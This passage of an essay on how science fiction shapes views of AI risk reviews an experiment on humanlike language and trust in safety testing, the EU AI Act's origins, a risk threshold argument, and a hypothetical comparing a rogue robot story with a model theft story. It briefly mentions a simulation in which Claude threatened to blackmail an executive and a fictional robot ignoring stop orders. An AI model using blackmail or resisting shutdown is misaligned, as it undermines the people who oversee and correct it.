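effect = (after − before, humanlike version) − (after − before, plain version)

The table gives this effect averaged over the two technologies, calculated from the published group averages. The last column is a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the data are if the language has no effect than if it has an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible.

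| Belief | Scale | Effect of humanlike language | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans may lose control of AI | Five points | +0.03 | 7.1 |
| Testing can prevent harm | Five points | −0.03 | 8.0 |
| The AI's rank for responsibility | 1 to 3 | −0.01 | 7.3 |

Someone who started with even odds on whether the language affects confidence in testing should end up about 89 percent sure that it doesn't. This figure depends on the researchers' assumption that effects on the five-point scales would typically be around half a point. When they halved the assumed effect, the Bayes factor for testing among readers of the language-model texts fell from 3.1 to 1.7, which is almost no evidence either way. The experiment therefore counts against a large effect from one sitting, but not against a small one or the effect of years of reading.

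The result fits the experiments on the "killer robots" label, where changing the name made little difference. But the humanlike models in these texts weren't hostile, so the experiment didn't test the hostile, humanlike AI shown in the films.

Another group of 97 people instead read warnings that covered catastrophic risks, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude model threatened to blackmail an executive. Their average confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, so part of the fall could come from the change in questions. But in the other four groups, confidence rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points on the same before-and-after questions. Compared with those groups, the warnings lowered confidence by about half a point.

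I would treat that estimate as rough. The reading test removed 3 of the 100 people who read the warnings but 38 of the 200 who read the plain text about language models, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than what they read.

Still, this is the most direct sign that a frightening picture of AI could turn people away from a dull measure. The texts were non-fiction, and the questions were about whether testing works, not whether the law should require it. Someone who learns that tests can miss dangerous behaviour might give up on testing and want a ban, or might want much better tests.

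### The stories behind European AI law

EUIdeas' *Science Fiction and AI* (2021) reports that the European Parliament referred to Asimov's three laws in a 2017 resolution on robotics. It suggests that policymakers may find it easier to look to stories when they can't readily understand a new technology.

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, owes more to real events. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, traces most of it to scandals that began around 2016. Amazon had developed a recruitment tool that marked down women's applications, and a Dutch fraud detection system had wrongly flagged thousands of families as benefit cheats. The Act therefore has strict rules for AI in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

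ChatGPT didn't fit this design, so negotiators had to hurriedly add rules for general-purpose models. By Boine's account, they consulted people who worried about catastrophic risks from human-level AI. The new rules, which apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, require risk assessments, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), cybersecurity and incident reporting. These are almost exactly the dull measures that science fiction supposedly leads people to neglect, even though we should see that effect here if it exists.

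The Act still left a gap. A companion chatbot can harm a vulnerable teenager, but it takes far less computing power to train than the models the Act singles out, and it doesn't fit the older categories either. Boine concludes that the stories policymakers believe determine which dangers they regulate. Here, those stories were about biased software and growing computing power, so keeping science fiction out of the debate would not have closed the gap.

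Boine's account is about lawmakers, and there is little sign that the public neglects dull measures. Americans support the disclosure of safety test results about as widely as they support an off switch, but pollsters named both measures in their questions. To find out whether people neglect testing or security, pollsters would have to ask an open-ended question about what the government should do about AI.

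### When a real danger sounds like a film

People can also dismiss a danger because it resembles a film. Vicsek and Pinter raise this possibility, and a few of their students had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so negative. Commentators sometimes use the resemblance as a reason to dismiss the danger. An article in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, concludes that "science fiction is no foundation for serious policymaking". CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* says of those who warn about AI, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not", and groups the AI threat with peak oil and the "zombie apocalypse".

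Dismissing a danger because it resembles a film reverses the mistake Yudkowsky describes, which is to treat fiction as evidence that a danger is real. A film isn't evidence either way. A list of disasters that never happened also proves little about extinction, because nobody would survive an extinction to add it to the list.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, puts a rough number on how improbable a catastrophe has to be before people can ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the agency put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a danger to everyone alive, Price looks for a stricter standard and takes commercial aviation, with about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year:

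3 / (100,000 × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million

Price rounds this to 1 in 10 million and treats it as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. By that standard, anyone who wants to set the danger aside has to be at least 99.99999 percent sure it won't happen. An estimated 1 percent chance of extinction is 100,000 times that limit.

One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny and that leading scientists in the field share the concern. Sceptics dispute those probabilities, so this answer won't persuade all of them. The aviation limit is also a risk per flight, and it isn't clear whether the equivalent for AI is a year, a new model or the whole future of the technology. But the limit is so low that even a large adjustment would leave most stated estimates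 of AI risk above it.

Price's argument is about whether to take the danger seriously. It doesn't tell anyone which law to pass. If a measure removes a share r of a risk with probability p, its expected benefit is

benefit = p × r × loss

A larger loss increases the benefit of every measure by the same factor, so the choice between measures depends on r and cost. A ban on humanoid robots would not reduce the danger from software in a data centre, however severe.

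### Fiction as a shared vocabulary

People have to describe unfamiliar dangers somehow, and history has few examples of a new technology that threatened everyone. Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that both experts and citizens turn to fiction for this reason. Some of the Budapest students also valued the films for raising questions about control and dependence.

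Other kinds of fiction could give people more images of AI to draw on. Arnett (2024), a law professor, argues that an Afrofuturist perspective is important for understanding AI's potential harms and developing regulation. This perspective places new technology within Black people's continuing struggle against inequality. It can also help people imagine AI that serves Black communities, the kind of hopeful picture that the students in Budapest found difficult to come up with.

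A shared reference saves explanation but can hide disagreement. Someone who compares an AI system to the Terminator may mean that it is a weapon, that it resists being turned off, or only that it has a metal body, and each meaning calls for a different rule.

### A rogue robot and a stolen model

Suppose one person reads a story about a warehouse robot that decides humans are a threat. It ignores orders to stop and attacks the staff until a technician destroys it. Another reads about thieves who trick an employee of an AI company into giving them a password. The thieves copy the company's best model onto their own computers, remove its safeguards and use it to shut down hospitals. The company discovers the theft but tells nobody for a month.

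The table shows how each measure might look to the two readers.

| Measure | After the robot story | After the theft story |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | Would have ended the attack | The company can't switch off the thieves' copy |
| Ban on humanlike robots | Removes the danger | Irrelevant |
| Security rules for AI companies | Seem irrelevant | Would have made the theft harder |
| Duty to report incidents | Seems too late to help | Would have given the hospitals a warning |
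| Safety tests | Might have shown that the robot resists orders | Might have shown that the model needed better protection |
| Pause on more powerful AI | The robot might not exist | There might be no such model to steal |

Both readers choose reasonably, because their measures would have worked in the story they read. Each would be wrong only if the real danger were more like the other story. Some measures, such as tests and a pause, make sense for both stories.

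The robot story could also support less dramatic measures if it began earlier. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore asks how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them, which robot-apocalypse stories leave out. If the story showed that a manager had connected the warehouse robot to the door locks and hidden two earlier failures, readers would have a reason to want incident reports and limits on what the robot could control, even though it would be just as humanlike and hostile.

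The story of the breach of Australia's Medicare portal was similar, because OpenAI's slow warning was part of the scandal and led naturally to a duty to report incidents.

Researchers could test the distortion argument by randomly assigning people to read the short robot story, the longer one with the manager, the theft story, or no story, and then asking them to divide a fixed budget among the six measures. The budget needs to be fixed because people tend to approve of almost every safety measure when they can have them all. If the argument is right, people who read the short robot story should give less to security and incident reporting than people who read no story.
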